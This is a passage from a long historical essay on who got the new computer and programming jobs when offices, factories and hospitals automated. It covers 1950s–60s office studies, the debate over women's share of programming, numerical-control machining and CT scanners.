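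Her case was unusual. Women held 53 percent of the jobs in the affected units but 11 percent of those in the computer units. Managers said women left too often to be worth training and that operators had to work late shifts. People aged 45 or over made up 23 percent of the affected units and 10 percent of the computer staff, and no office hired anyone of that age from outside for computer work. Officials often thought older employees were slow to learn, though many also considered them more responsible. A few offices reported that qualified older people were reluctant to apply.

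The length of the training does not seem to have been much of an obstacle. New programmers generally took four or five weeks of classes, usually from the computer's manufacturer, and learned the rest on the job. The companies paid for the classes and for the employees' time. They rarely offered displaced clerks formal retraining, because most of the clerks were moved to similar clerical work, but one company gave 18 routine clerks a week's training as keypunch operators.

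In the seven offices with unions, contracts gave long-serving employees some protection. Companies had to announce openings that the contract covered, but seniority decided who got the job only when applicants had roughly equal ability. Unions usually had some influence over programmer and operator jobs, but companies treated methods analysts as part of management.

At one company, managers at first put programmers outside the contract too. After long negotiations they agreed to fill the jobs under its rules on promotion and seniority, and the people chosen were well qualified. This is only one office, and Weinberg does not say how many of those people came from affected units, but it suggests that employers could have given more weight to long service without getting worse programmers.

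### Who could check the new system

Even after accountants moved into programming, the computer unit lacked some of the old office staff's knowledge. At one insurance company, supervisors who felt that the new unit had lowered their standing were reluctant to explain their procedures to it. A programmer who did not hear about an exception could leave it out of the program, and the computer would then handle every such case wrongly.

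Most companies ran the old and new methods side by side for some months, and Paschell and Willis reported that this sometimes lasted a year or more. Clerks went on preparing all or part of the payroll or the bills while the computer did the same work. The main purpose was to have a backup if the computer failed, but the office also had two sets of results to compare. The office lost this way of checking the computer's work once the computer ran smoothly and the company reassigned the people who knew the old method.

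Reassigned clerks might still have noticed a wrong bill if they saw one. The Bureau's researchers were studying employment, so they did not ask about this or count the errors that anyone caught. Their figures show that few of the displaced staff went to work with the computer, but not how many of the others a company could have called on when the computer went wrong.

### Large companies in good years

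The companies in Weinberg's study were among the largest in the United States, with about 4,000 people in an average office, so they could usually find another job for a displaced clerk. The study also covered a prosperous period, from 1955 to mid-1957, and nobody knew whether enough people would quit during a recession to prevent layoffs. One company, whose business had since contracted, cut staff at the end of 1958 in a group whose work had moved to the computer, too late to be included in the study's count of nine layoffs.

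The one-year follow-up could also miss later promotions, since a clerk who became a programmer in the third year would not be among the 52. And the companies had computerized only their first few operations and planned to computerize many more.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' later study, *Impact of Office Automation in the Insurance Industry*, helps with some of these doubts. It drew on two mail surveys in 1963, and 206 companies with computers gave details of about 15,000 people who worked directly with the machines. At the 35 companies that reported where such employees had come from, 72 percent had come from inside the company. The proportion was about 90 percent for console operators and supervisors, 78 percent for systems analysts and 60 percent for programmers.

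Both studies found that companies filled most computer jobs from their own staff. The overall figures of 81 and 72 percent are not directly comparable, because the insurance survey counted keypunch operators and supporting clerks, who made up about 60 percent of its total, while Weinberg left keypunch operators out. The figures for programming are easier to compare. Outsiders held 22 percent of the planning and programming jobs in the 20 offices. In the insurance survey they held 22 percent of the analysts' jobs but 40 percent of the programmers'. Outsiders may have been taking a larger share of programming jobs as the occupation grew, although the two samples differ too much to be sure.

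The insurance survey does not show how displaced workers fared, because it recorded whether people came from inside the company but not whether the computer had taken over their old work. If keypunch and clerical jobs are counted as computer jobs, displaced workers' share of computer jobs could have been well above 6 percent, because people from the old punched-card rooms could do keypunch and clerical work with little retraining.

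The later Bureau of Labor Statistics study concluded that companies were finding it harder than in the 1950s to absorb displaced clerks through growth and resignations. About 70 percent of the computer installations reported cuts in tabulating-machine operators, the group that had supplied half of the auxiliary equipment operators in the earlier study. In companies with at least five years' experience of computers, office employment grew by 13 percent in 1954–57 but only 7 percent in 1960–63. In companies newer to computers, it kept growing by 10 or 11 percent in each three-year period. The Bureau warned that young women leaving high school might find fewer openings in insurance offices.

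The Bureau also studied a public employer. *Impact of office automation in the Internal Revenue Service* (Riche and Alliston, 1963) examined how computers affected staffing at the federal tax agency "during the first stages of the changeover". A case study of one agency can show how a large public employer managed the change, but it cannot test whether the percentages from the private offices hold more widely. Like Weinberg's study, it was also too early to show the longer-term effects on staff.

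### The coding clerk and the compiler

Paschell and Willis listed the jobs that a young person might find in an office with a large computer:

| Job | Duties |
|---|---|
| Project planner | Plan and manage the installation of the system |
| Systems analyst | Outline how to program an operation |
| Programmer | Write the detailed instructions |
| Coding clerk | Convert the programmer's instructions into the machine's code |
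| Console operator | Run the computer from its central controls and keep operating records |
| Peripheral equipment operator | Run printers and converters, and report faults |
| Keypunch operator | Punch data or coded instructions onto cards |
| Data typist | Type data or coded instructions onto magnetic tape |
| Tape librarian | File, index and issue the tapes |

Coding clerks did specification work, but somebody else had already made the difficult decisions, and the clerks translated these carefully by fixed rules. The job looks like the natural opening for a displaced clerk, but Paschell and Willis noted that many companies employed no coding clerks because their programmers did the coding themselves. The six types of computer job that Weinberg described in the 20 offices did not include coding clerk. Programmers there turned their own instructions into machine code and then tested them.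 Insurance companies did have "coding clerks" in 1963, but they put codes on information for the keypunch operators and had nothing to do with programs.

So there were probably few separate program coders in business offices when compilers began to do their work. A compiler translates instructions written in a form convenient for people into code that a machine can run. To calculate somebody's pay in machine code, a programmer had to tell the computer to fetch the hours from one numbered storage location, multiply them by the rate in another, and put the answer in a third. In Fortran, which IBM released in 1957 mainly for scientific work, the programmer could write PAY = HOURS * RATE. COBOL, a business language that followed in 1960, used something closer to English: MULTIPLY HOURS BY RATE GIVING PAY. In both cases the compiler produced the machine code and kept track of where the numbers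 were stored.

This saved a great deal of labor, but only in one part of the job. Paschell and Willis divided programming into four steps: analyzing the problem, drawing the flow chart, writing the detailed instructions, and making sure the program worked. Coding came at the end of the third step. In 1958 they reported that libraries of tested programs and "automatic programming", as people then called such tools, had already removed some of the routine work. They thought wider use might reduce the need for some types of programmer and raise the qualifications required of others, but they expected the occupation to grow.

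Programmers who had done their own coding were displaced in the narrow sense that a machine had taken over one of their tasks. They already did the planning and testing, so unlike the clerks, they did not have to compete for the remaining work. Their experience is therefore a poor guide to what happens when one group plans the work and another carries it out.

Some of COBOL's promoters hoped that managers would be able to read programs and perhaps write their own. A manager could follow the line about hours and rates. But to write a working payroll program, the manager would also have had to decide how the computer should handle overtime, a missing time card or an employee who left midweek, and then test all of those cases. The English words did not make these decisions easier, and programming remained mainly a job for specialists.

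The insurance survey fits that account. In January 1963, about three years after COBOL appeared, the 206 companies employed 3,290 planners, analysts and programmers. More than half of the companies that answered expected to need more planning and programming staff by 1966, which they would hardly have expected if they thought managers would take over the work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics did not report which languages the companies used or whether any managers had tried programming, so a few may have.

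## Records on whether women were pushed out of programming

All six of ENIAC's first operators were women, but by about 1957 men held nearly nine in ten of the jobs in the computer units that Weinberg studied. A popular explanation is that programming began as women's work and men took it over once it gained status. The wartime human computers were nearly all women, so if this explanation is right, the women displaced by machines may have moved up into programming and then lost those jobs to men.

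The historian Nathan Ensmenger has done the most to develop this argument. *Beards, Sandals, and Other Signs of Rugged Individualism* (Ensmenger, 2015) argues that during the 1960s and 1970s male experts turned work that people thought of as routine, and therefore suitable for women, into a respected and well-paid profession. In an earlier post, *The Cult of Masculinity in Computing* (2014), he dates the change to the late 1950s and 1960s. Both date ranges are specific enough to check against membership lists and surveys.

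### Tests, personality profiles and professional bodies

Stanford's *Researcher reveals how “Computer Geeks” replaced “Computer Girls”* summarizes a talk in which Ensmenger explained how he thinks men replaced women in programming. ENIAC's managers hired women because they expected programming to be clerical. When it turned out to be hard, employers began to train men and to compare the work with chess or mathematics. They kept hiring women because programmers were scarce, but their new hiring methods favored men.

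One was the aptitude test. By 1962 an estimated 80 percent of businesses used one to hire programmers, and half of those used IBM's, according to Ensmenger's *Programmer aptitude?*. The tests relied heavily on mathematical puzzles, and boys were more likely than girls to have taken mathematics at school. Ensmenger also found that copies of the answers circulated in college fraternities and Elks lodges, which did not admit women. Much business programming needed little mathematics, as a review in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2013) points out, so a test could keep out good candidates without finding better ones. Ensmenger quotes a 1968 book by H. A. Rhee about a successful computer team that included a former farmer, a former keypunch operator, a musician and a mathematics graduate, who was considered the least competent.

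But tests may also have helped some women. An essay in Confluence, a New York University publication, argues that the tests made programming more approachable because a woman who scored well could get a job on her supposedly innate ability. Deciding between these views would require the pass rates of men and women and some idea of whom employers would have hired without a test, but neither side offers such figures.

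Some employers also looked for a programming personality. Much of this drew on a 1967 study by Dallis Perry and William Cannon of the System Development Corporation. Ensmenger's lecture slides, *Making Programming masculine* (2011), reproduce its first page. Perry and Cannon gave 1,378 programmers the Strong Vocational Interest Blank, a questionnaire that compares a person's likes and dislikes with those of people in various occupations. They recruited 1,170 of the programmers through 91 organizations and the other 208 through two professional societies. The main analysis covered only 1,003 of them, all men, who had at least two years' experience, did little supervising and said they were satisfied with programming. These men were more interested than other professional men in problem solving, mathematics and mechanical pursuits, and less interested in people.

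Perry and Cannon used half the sample to build a scoring key from the answers typical of programmers. The key distinguished programmers in the other half well from men in general. An employer who used it on a woman would have learned how closely her interests resembled those of contented male programmers, not whether she could program. The key could help preserve a male majority, but it can't explain how men became the majority, since the men in the sample already had the jobs. The same journal published *Vocational interests of female computer programmers* a year later, in 1968.

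Ensmenger's third mechanism is the professional body. In *Masculinity and the Machine Man*, Haigh (2010) follows one that supervisors of punched-card departments founded in 1951, later called the Data Processing Management Association. At first it admitted only supervisors, which excluded keypunch operators, nearly all of whom were women. In Haigh's view, the supervisors insisted that theirs was a man's job because so many women around them did low-paid office work, and they feared slipping to the same level. Women made up about 10 percent of the Kansas City members in 1953, but only 2 percent of members in a 1964 national survey. The share may have fallen, but one city's chapter is a poor guide to the whole association.

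### Rules in the British civil service

In Britain the evidence of exclusion is more direct, because the government wrote the exclusion into its rules. Hicks's *Sexism Is a Feature, Not a Bug* describes the civil service's "machine grades", which were jobs for the women who ran its office machines and later its computers. In 1955 the service began to phase in equal pay, but only for categories in which men and women had identical job titles. Hardly any men worked in the machine grades, so the women there did not get equal pay, and people began to call these jobs the "excluded grades". The Treasury reasoned that the women's low pay had become the market rate for the work.

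Hicks's best-known example is a woman who spent 1959 programming, running and testing computers at the government's main computing center while training two newly hired men who had no computing experience. The men then moved into management, and the center demoted her to an assistant's post below them. In *Britain's Sexist Campaign to Sell Computers*, Hicks quotes a description of her as having "a good brain and a special flair" for the work.

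In 1958 a British manufacturer sent Andrina Wood, one of its operators, abroad to demonstrate a new computer. The company magazine mentioned, almost as an afterthought, that she had written all the programs for the demonstration. Hicks calls Wood an operator in one account and a programmer in another. As at ENIAC, many women had the title of operator but did both jobs.

The woman demoted in 1959 might have had bad managers. A later government rule is stronger evidence because it applied to everyone in the machine grades. As computers came to look like tools for running the state, the government created a new class of computer jobs close to management. It barred women in the machine grades from applying, so none of them moved up into those jobs, however able they were.

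The policy met even its own goals poorly, since most of the young men the government trained at great expense left within a year for jobs unrelated to computers. While they stayed, they outranked women who knew the machines better. Hicks doesn't report how many programming mistakes got through as a result, but a manager like that would have had to rely on subordinates to notice them.

Meanwhile many women who could program were out of work or about to be, since promotion for women in government computing stopped at around 30. Stephanie Shirley, who had left the civil service after it repeatedly passed her over, founded Freelance Programmers in 1962 and hired mostly women who wanted to work from home. The government and large companies became her clients, so employers who would not keep such women on staff paid her firm for their work. One of her employees, Ann Moffatt, led the programming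 of Concorde's flight recorder from her kitchen table while looking after a baby.

Hicks also argues that this waste of skilled people helped destroy the British computer industry. That claim is harder to establish, since by Hicks's own account American employers discriminated in much the same way, and the American industry survived because the country was richer and had more workers.

### What the membership lists show

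Neither Ensmenger's mechanisms nor Hicks's rules show how many programmers were women in any given year. Misa (2021), in *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Computing*, tried to find out from old lists naming more than 50,000 people. Some were members of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society founded in 1947, or went to its conferences. The rest belonged to six user groups, in which organizations with the same make of computer or the same software exchanged programs and complained to the manufacturer.

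In May 1948 the ACM had 27 women and 330 men whose first names Misa could identify, so women were 7.6 percent of the total. They were 8.6 percent in 1949 and 7.6 percent in 1952. Several of the women were famous, including Grace Hopper and two of the ENIAC operators, Jean Bartik and Ruth Lichterman. Misa thinks their prominence led people to imagine that women had been a majority.

Women's share then rose slowly in most of the user groups. At SHARE, the group for IBM computers, it reached roughly 12 percent by 1973, according to Misa (2024), in *Women's Participation in Computing*. It reached 15 percent in the Univac group in the mid-1980s and 30 percent among users of the Mark IV software package in 1980. It fell only in the group for Digital's computers, from 9.5 to 8.2 percent between 1968 and 1976. In the whole computing workforce, according to government figures, women's share was 22.5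 percent in 1970 and peaked at 38 percent in the mid-1980s. By 2011 it had fallen to 27 percent.

If men had been driving women out in the 1960s and 1970s, these shares should have fallen in those decades. Misa also looked for the source of a common claim that women once made up 30 to 50 percent of programmers. Ensmenger had cited a 1974 trade report, but it mentions women on only two pages. One is about a single programming group at IBM, and the other contains speculation about a woman's role as the team's "mother."

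"The Computer Girls," a 1967 *Cosmopolitan* article, is Ensmenger's favorite source and fits Misa's figures fairly well. The article, which opens Ensmenger's chapter *Making Programming Masculine*, reported that the United States already had more than 20,000 women programmers. That same year, *Fortune* reported an estimate of at least 100,000 programmers in total. Both numbers are rough, but together they suggest that about one programmer in five was a woman.

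### Guessing sex from a first name

Misa mostly inferred people's sex from their first names. Committee reports that used "Mr", "Mrs" or "Miss" settled some cases, as did oral histories. For the rest, Misa could look up how many American boys and girls had received each name in Social Security records, which go back to births in 1880. Context still mattered, because a Jean from Quebec was probably a man and a Jean from Ohio probably a woman. Misa could identify the sex of 80 to 100 percent of the people at user-group meetings, and left out those who gave only initials or had ambiguous names.

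As a check, Misa analyzed the ACM's 1949 roster of 435 people in two ways. Counting by hand gave 8.55 percent women, and adding up the probability that each name belonged to a woman gave 8.52 percent. The close match suggests that the names were classified reliably, but both methods set aside most members who gave only initials. If women were more likely than men to use initials, perhaps to avoid prejudice, both counts would be too low. Shirley found that potential clients ignored her letters until she signed them "Steve," a name Misa's method would have counted as a man's.

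Still, the people Misa could not identify are too few to raise the share of women to the claimed 30 to 50 percent. Suppose a list from the 1950s has 1,000 names, and Misa can identify 800 of them, including 80 women. Even if the other 200 were all women, the total would be 280, or 28 percent.

### Did the lists leave out junior staff?

A more serious objection is that companies sent senior people to conferences, so Misa's lists would miss women if they were mostly junior programmers or operators. Misa concedes that no user group, except possibly SHARE, comes close to being a representative sample. The lists also omit the Data Processing Management Association, which Haigh says was by far the largest computing association until the 1970s.

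Surveys of whole workforces offer a way to test the objection, because they include people whose employers never sent them anywhere:

| People counted | Year | Women | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers, trade survey | 1960 | Under 15% | Haigh |
| Programmers, census | 1970 | 23% | Haigh |
| Systems analysts, census | 1970 | 14% | Haigh |
| Computer operators, census | 1970 | 29% | Haigh |
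| Keypunch operators, census | 1970 | 89% | Haigh |
| Programmers, trade survey | 1971 | 21% | Haigh |
| People at SHARE meetings | 1973 | About 12% | Misa |
| Programmers, government survey | 1982 | 34% | Haigh |

The objection is right about the level. In the early 1970s women's share of programmers was nearly twice their share of the people at SHARE meetings, which was closer to their share of the better-paid systems analysts. But it doesn't bring back the takeover, because women's share also rose in the surveys that included junior staff. The trade surveys were large, too. The one in 1960 covered almost 500 companies, and the one in 1971 covered more than 60,000 workers at 1,443 installations. (Misa prints 600,000, which would mean over 400 people at each installation and is presumably a slip.)

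The figures for operators do not show men taking over from women either. In 1958, a doctoral student, Melvin Edwards, surveyed 42 punched-card departments in Oklahoma City and found that women were 24 percent of the machine operators. Nationally, women were 29 percent of computer operators in 1970 and 59 percent in 1980. Haigh suspects that part of the increase between 1970 and 1980 came from reclassifying typists and clerks who had started to use computers.

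The evidence is thinner for the 1950s, when nobody surveyed programmers nationally. But Weinberg counted few women in the computer units, even with junior staff included, so women are unlikely to have made up a large share of American business programmers then.

The surveys also suggest why 30 to 50 percent sounds plausible. In the early 1970s, women held roughly 45 percent of all data-processing jobs, but the vast majority of these women did data entry. Counting keypunch operators as computer workers would therefore have made the field look nearly half female, even though most programmers were men.

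### Different countries, jobs and periods

Much of the disagreement arises because the historians are describing different people. Hicks writes about Britain, where the government was the largest computer user and could shut a whole class of women out of the better jobs. Misa's lists are largely American, and a rise in the share of women at American user groups does not contradict a ban in the British civil service.

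Even within the United States, women could enter programming in growing numbers while employers kept them out of the best jobs. Joan Greenbaum, a programmer who became a teacher, reported in the mid-1970s that women were filling the lower-ranking jobs in applications programming, while the higher-ranking ones went mainly to college-educated men. *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Software Engineering* (Misa, 2025) examined about 6,000 authors at software engineering's leading research conference between 1976 and 2010, and found statistically significant exclusion of women in a dozen of those years.

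Ensmenger's evidence on tests and stereotypes could also be right even if the number of women programmers never fell. Employers may have come to picture a programmer as an unsociable man while still hiring more women because they needed everyone they could get. In that case, the tests may have slowed women's entry. But the American figures do rule out, at least for business computing, the claim that women were once the majority of programmers and that men replaced them in the 1960s and 1970s.

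Women's share did later decline, though the timing depends on whether one counts students or working programmers. Women were 37 percent of computer science undergraduates in 1985 and 18 percent by the time of Ensmenger's Stanford talk. *Excerpt*, a passage from Ensmenger's book on the history of programmers, also dates the fall in enrollment to the mid-1980s. Among working programmers, Haigh found that women's share stayed at about 37 percent from 1982 to 1992 and was around 25 percent in the early 2000s. Misa describes women as leaving computing after the mid-1980s peak. From Haigh's figures, it seems more likely that men were joining faster, since the number of women in computing jobs hardly changed after 1992 while the number of men doubled.

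### When a sex ratio can show who displaced workers lost out to

None of these percentages directly measures the displaced workers' share of the new jobs. They can stand in for that share only where nearly all the displaced workers were women, as in the wartime computing rooms. If all of them were women, the women's share of the new jobs is an upper limit on the displaced workers' share. For example, if 15 of the 100 people hired to program the machine are women, the displaced workers got at most 15 of the jobs, and possibly none, because the women hired could be recent graduates who had never done the old work.

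Even that limit disappears if the displaced group includes many men. About three-quarters of the punched-card machine operators in Oklahoma City were men. If a computer had replaced a large group like that, former operators could have filled all 100 programming jobs, and 85 of them could still have been men. Weinberg needed personnel records to find that few programmers came from the tabulating machines, because a sex ratio could not have shown it.

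Nearly all keypunch operators were women. In the 1950s and 1960s, computers increased the need for them rather than displacing them, because offices had to put so much information onto cards before a computer could use it. But keypunch operators had difficulty moving into other jobs. In Oklahoma City, only 3 percent of the machine operators and none of the supervisors had started as keypunch operators.

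The British machine grades were nearly all women too, but a sex ratio would be misleading even there. In the mid-1960s the government became so short of programmers that it let some women into its new technical grades, until the shortage eased in 1967. It accepted them only from the ordinary office grades, so the share of women in the better computer jobs would have risen while the women in the machine grades, who had been running the machines, still could not apply.

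## Field studies of who programs machines in factories and hospitals

The British civil service used a written rule to keep the women who ran its computers out of the jobs above theirs. Harry Braverman, an American Marxist who had trained as a coppersmith, described how employers could get a similar result without one. His book *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) starts from the fact that an employer buys a worker's time, but how much work gets done in that time depends partly on the worker. A skilled worker who plans the job also knows how long it should take, and the manager may have to take the worker's word for it. So managers study the work, move the planning into an office and send instructions back. A machine that follows coded instructions takes this further, because it can shape the metal without an operator who understands the plan. The person left at the machine costs less, as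 Babbage had pointed out, and is easier to replace.

People usually call this argument the deskilling thesis. It describes jobs that come to need less skill, though a machinist in such a job may keep the old skill for years. Jeremy Brecher, a labor historian, thought the argument left out how workers respond. If managers design jobs partly to prevent resistance, then who has power in the workplace matters as much as the skill each job needs.

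Braverman's thesis predicts that specification work will go to office staff wherever the employer can arrange it. Metal cutting is a good test of this because engineers in the late 1940s had two ways to automate it, and only one took the planning away from the machinist.

### Two ways to automate a machine tool

Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal to shape. Machinists traditionally worked them with cranks and levers and judged the cut by touch, sound and sight. After the Second World War, engineers knew how to make these machines follow electrical signals from a tape. According to *Social choice in machine design* (Noble, 1979), it was harder to get the right information onto the tape.

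General Electric (GE), the toolmaker Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed a method called record-playback in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made the first part in the ordinary way while magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements. Playing back the tape then produced identical parts. Turing's method for imitating a human computer was to ask him how he did the work, but with record-playback the machinist only had to do the job once, and nobody had to put it into words.

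In numerical control, the other solution, a programmer uses the engineer's drawing to work out the path of the cutting tool, breaks it into separate moves and writes each one in a numerical code. A program for milling a straight slot three inches long might give the starting position, the depth, the speed of the cutter, the end position and a feed rate of six inches a minute, so that the cut takes 30 seconds. A curved aircraft part could need thousands of instructions. In principle, the operator only has to load the metal and press a button.

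Both methods meant the machinist no longer had to repeat the cuts, but numerical control also gave the specification work to someone else. The engineers who developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) expected few difficulties with that work, although hardly any of them had ever machined metal. They soon found that programming was the main obstacle to making the system profitable. Graduate students wrote the first programs by hand, which was slow and tedious.

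### Why numerical control won

Military money explains much of this. John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949, and MIT demonstrated a working machine three years later. Only one toolmaker invested its own money. In 1955 the Air Force created a market by agreeing to buy, install and maintain more than 100 machines in its contractors' factories, and to pay the contractors to learn to use them. By 1959 the military had spent at least $62 million on the technology.

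The air force also made its contractors adopt APT, a programming language that could control movement along five axes but needed a large computer and programmers who were good at mathematics. Aircraft companies could pass the expense on to the government, but most small metalworking firms could not afford it. Noble argues that the standard held back simpler languages for a decade.

Noble also thinks managers wanted to take control of production from machinists. Machinists could hold down their output to protect piece rates or make the work last, and managers found it hard to prove that a job should go faster. In 1946 machinists led the biggest strike in GE's history, and the company's engineers secretly began their automation project soon afterward. At a demonstration of record-playback, one visitor asked for a machine "that will do what we say, not what we do." A GE engineer who had worked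 on both systems told Noble that record-playback left the machinist in charge of speeds, cuts and output, while numerical control gave management that power, "and why shouldn't we have it?"

Noble concedes that numerical control had technical and economic advantages over record-playback. Record-playback could not produce the complicated four- and five-axis parts that the air force wanted, because nobody could make the cuts by hand for the machine to record. Numerical control was also expected to save more on the templates and fixtures that guide a tool or hold the metal in place. And because the government was paying, even managers who did not want to control machinists had good reason to choose it.

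Noble's case is stronger for simpler parts. Record-playback worked to the same thousandth of an inch, and the machinist could correct mistakes while making the recording. It is hard to say whether it would have been cheaper, because companies rarely checked whether a new machine had paid for itself. The interviews are good evidence that some managers and engineers wanted control over machinists, but they can't show that record-playback would have survived without that motive, because the air force's money and technical requirements also favored numerical control.

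Noble turned the research into a book, *Forces of Production* (1984), which had a "distinctly polarized reception," according to a memorial by the Society for the History of Technology. In a letter to the New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, who ran a toolmaking company in Michigan, objected that aerospace plants had fewer than 10 percent of the numerically controlled machines in use. Most were in job shops, which make small batches of parts to order, and Kuttner thought the work there was becoming more skilled, though an owner might be expected to think so. But Kuttner was right that Noble's history is mostly about aircraft companies and GE, which were unusual customers.

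### What operators still had to do

Noble criticized Braverman for assuming that managers got everything they wanted. Cutters wear down, rough castings vary, and metal clamped flat for cutting can spring back into a curve when released. Operators had to adjust for all of this and for mistakes in the programs. Many companies put unskilled people on the new machines at first, then quickly saw their error and raised the grade of the job.

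Operators also kept some control of the pace, because the machines had a dial for slowing the feed when a cut was going badly. In some shops Noble found every dial at 70 or 80 percent. At 70 percent, the 30-second slot takes 43 seconds. Some managers then programmed the machines to run at 130 percent of the intended rate, so that the slot takes 33 seconds with the dial at 70 percent. Others locked the dials, but then operators could not make the adjustments needed to produce good parts.

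Two managers at a Connecticut plant told Noble that operators could not write programs because they did not know how to set feeds and speeds. Noble pointed out that the same people probably set them on ordinary machines. The managers agreed, but said that operators would not understand the programming language. Noble replied that operators often read the punched tape to see what the machine was about to do, so they could catch a programmer's mistake before it ruined something. The managers agreed with that too, and one of them then admitted that they simply did not want operators to program.

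The workers who read the tapes no longer specified the work, but they kept much of their ability to check it. Researchers from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an agency that advised the US Congress, saw a similar division at a large aircraft plant in the early 1980s. OTA's *The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment* describes programmers making most of the decisions while operators controlled cutting speeds and feed rates. The machines still needed a skilled person to watch them, but operators said they were bored, and the researchers thought that taking away so much of the machining made it harder for them to stay engaged.

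### Plants where operators wrote programs

In the mid-1970s manufacturers began building a computer into each machine's controls. With computer numerical control, or CNC, an operator could change or write programs on the shop floor. Machinists could therefore take on specification work without transferring to another department, a move few of the clerks in Weinberg's offices had managed.

Noble compared two plants with similar CNC equipment, numbers of employees and products, including aircraft parts. At GE's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, only supervisors and programmers could edit programs, and managers often locked the controls. If a faulty program stopped a machine on the night shift, when no programmers were there, the machine was likely to stand idle until morning. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, operators learned programming and routinely edited the programs,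 changing the order of operations and sometimes the whole structure. When they had finished a batch to their satisfaction, they produced a corrected tape, and a programmer approved it for the library.

Kongsberg still employed programmers, who dealt with customers and wrote most of the programs for very complex parts. One of them told Noble that he did not mind operators changing his work, since "the operator knows best." Most of the programmers had learned programming while they were machine operators and then moved up, although Noble does not say what fraction of the operators did so.

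In 1971 the Norwegian metalworkers' union hired the government's computing center to study the new technology, and the project produced textbooks for union representatives. Kongsberg then created the post of "data shop steward" for a former assembly worker, who examined every new system before the company installed it. Norwegian law gave unions a right to information. Workers at GE's Lynn plant also challenged management, and a strike closed the whole plant for a month in 1965, but the disputes Noble describes at GE were over pay rates for the new machines. At Kongsberg the union also bargained over how the company would use them. Noble says the arrangement was unusual even in Norway.

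The Office of Technology Assessment also visited seven small metalworking shops in New England, with between 10 and 200 employees. Managers had bought numerically controlled machines partly because they thought good machinists were scarce and partly to get better control of the shop. Highly skilled machinists generally disliked the machines unless they had some part in the programming. At least some of the shops had operators do a little programming or gave them a little training in it. The researchers concluded that operators could do most of the programming, except for long and complicated programs that needed several hours of work away from the noise of the shop floor.

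### Kelley's surveys

Maryellen Kelley, a management researcher, used a national survey to find out which plants let blue-collar workers program machines. *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990) draws on production managers' answers from 1986 and 1987. Kelley took a random sample of plants in 21 industries, stratified by size to include enough large plants, since small ones outnumbered them. A Harvard study Kelley co-wrote, apparently from the same survey, covered more than 1,300 metalworking plants, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Greater Use of Automation in Industry Urged*.

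Kelley used logistic regression, which estimates how much each characteristic of a plant changes the odds of an outcome when the others stay the same. The model included the plant's technology and product market, its rules on jobs and promotion, its arrangements with labor, and the size and complexity of the organization. Technology and markets alone did not explain who programmed the machines. Workers were most likely to program them in small plants that belonged to small firms, even after Kelley allowed for differences in equipment and products. This supports Kuttner's objection to generalizing from aerospace companies.

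Kelley (1989), in *Alternative Forms of Work Organization Under Programmable Automation*, concluded that white-collar and blue-collar workers typically shared control of the machines. Where they share control, the programmer might write the first version and the operator correct it, so knowing who "does the programming" can leave unclear how the two divide the decisions. The surveys do not fit Braverman's thesis well, but they do not show machinists taking over either.

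A high share of plants with operator programming could also make machinists' prospects look better than they are. Suppose an area has 90 shops with 5 operators each and 10 factories with 200 each, and operators write programs in 60 of the shops and none of the factories. Operators then program in 60 percent of the plants, but those plants employ only 300 of the 2,450 operators, or 12 percent.

A survey taken at one time also cannot show what happened to individual machinists. An operator who was programming in 1987 might have run the shop's manual machines for 20 years or have arrived the year before from a technical college. The survey would have missed any machinists who left when the new equipment came. Operator programming was more common in small shops, but Kelley's data cannot show whether a small shop would stop the practice if it grew.

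### Britain and West Germany

Countries with the same machines divided the programming work differently, so the technology alone did not determine who did it. Arndt Sorge and three colleagues compared the use of CNC in Britain and West Germany in *Microelectronics and manpower in manufacturing* (1983). In a thesis classifying operators' and supervisors' skills in the two countries, Chiles (1986) discusses why the outcomes differed and notes that German companies made more use of high-level skills on the shop floor. German firms were also more likely than American ones to have the same person program and operate a machine.

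German industry had automated at least as much as American industry. Adler (1991), in *Capitalizing on New Manufacturing Technologies*, reports that 49 percent of machine tools in Germany were numerically controlled, compared with 40 percent in the United States. Training is a more likely reason for the difference than automation. The United States had only about 300,000 registered apprentices in any year of the 1980s, and more than 60 percent of them were in the building trades, which left fewer than 120,000 for all other trades combined. West Germany put a much larger share of its young people through apprenticeships, so a German manager who wanted operators to program could more easily find people with the background for it.

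The causation may have run both ways, since companies that expect operators to plan their own work have more reason to train apprentices. Noble similarly argued that American companies had cut back apprenticeships and then cited a "shortage" of machinists as a reason for buying machines that were supposed to need fewer of them.

### CT scanners in two hospitals

In factories, managers usually had the authority to decide who programmed. Hospitals are different because the doctors who know the most about disease also outrank the technologists who run the equipment. Stephen Barley observed what happened to this arrangement when two Massachusetts hospitals acquired their first body scanners, and described it in *Technology as an occasion for structuring* (1986). These computed tomography (CT) scanners take X-ray measurements from many angles and use a computer to turn them into images of slices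 through the body. Someone has to decide how to carry out each scan, and someone has to interpret the images.

Barley followed radiologists and technologists before the CT scanners arrived and for nearly nine months afterward. *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (Black, Carlile and Repenning, 2004) summarizes his observations in detail. The hospital he called Suburban started with one radiologist and two technologists who had used CT before, plus two technologists from elsewhere in the department. The radiologist explained what he wanted, and as the technologists proved competent, he let them make more decisions themselves. By the end of the third week they were solving problems together.

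In the fourth week, five radiologists with no CT experience began to take turns in the unit. They had far more medical training than the technologists, but much of their knowledge of ordinary X-ray images did not help them run the scanner or know what its images should look like. The technologists had been working with those images every day. Soon radiologists were asking technologists about signs of disease, and technologists were offering interpretations, which reversed their normal roles. Some technologists tried to hide that they were teaching the doctors. Barley wrote that the technologists came to feel "the radiologists knew less than they rightfully should."

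The radiologists were embarrassed and afraid of making a serious mistake, and some blamed technologists for faults in the machine. Eventually they withdrew to their office, and the technologists made the routine decisions about scans. The technologists gained specification work, but the people with the most medical knowledge were no longer in the room when the scans were made. A radiologist who looks only at the finished images may not be able to tell that a different scan would have shown more.

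The other hospital, Urban, began with one experienced radiologist from outside, another who had kept up with the research, and eight technologists from other kinds of imaging. All eight had less experience than the radiologists. The radiologists gave orders without explaining them, sometimes contradicted themselves and often took over the controls. The technologists could find no method in the orders, so they kept asking what to do next. The radiologists took these questions as a sign that the technologists were not trying to learn, and controlled them more closely.

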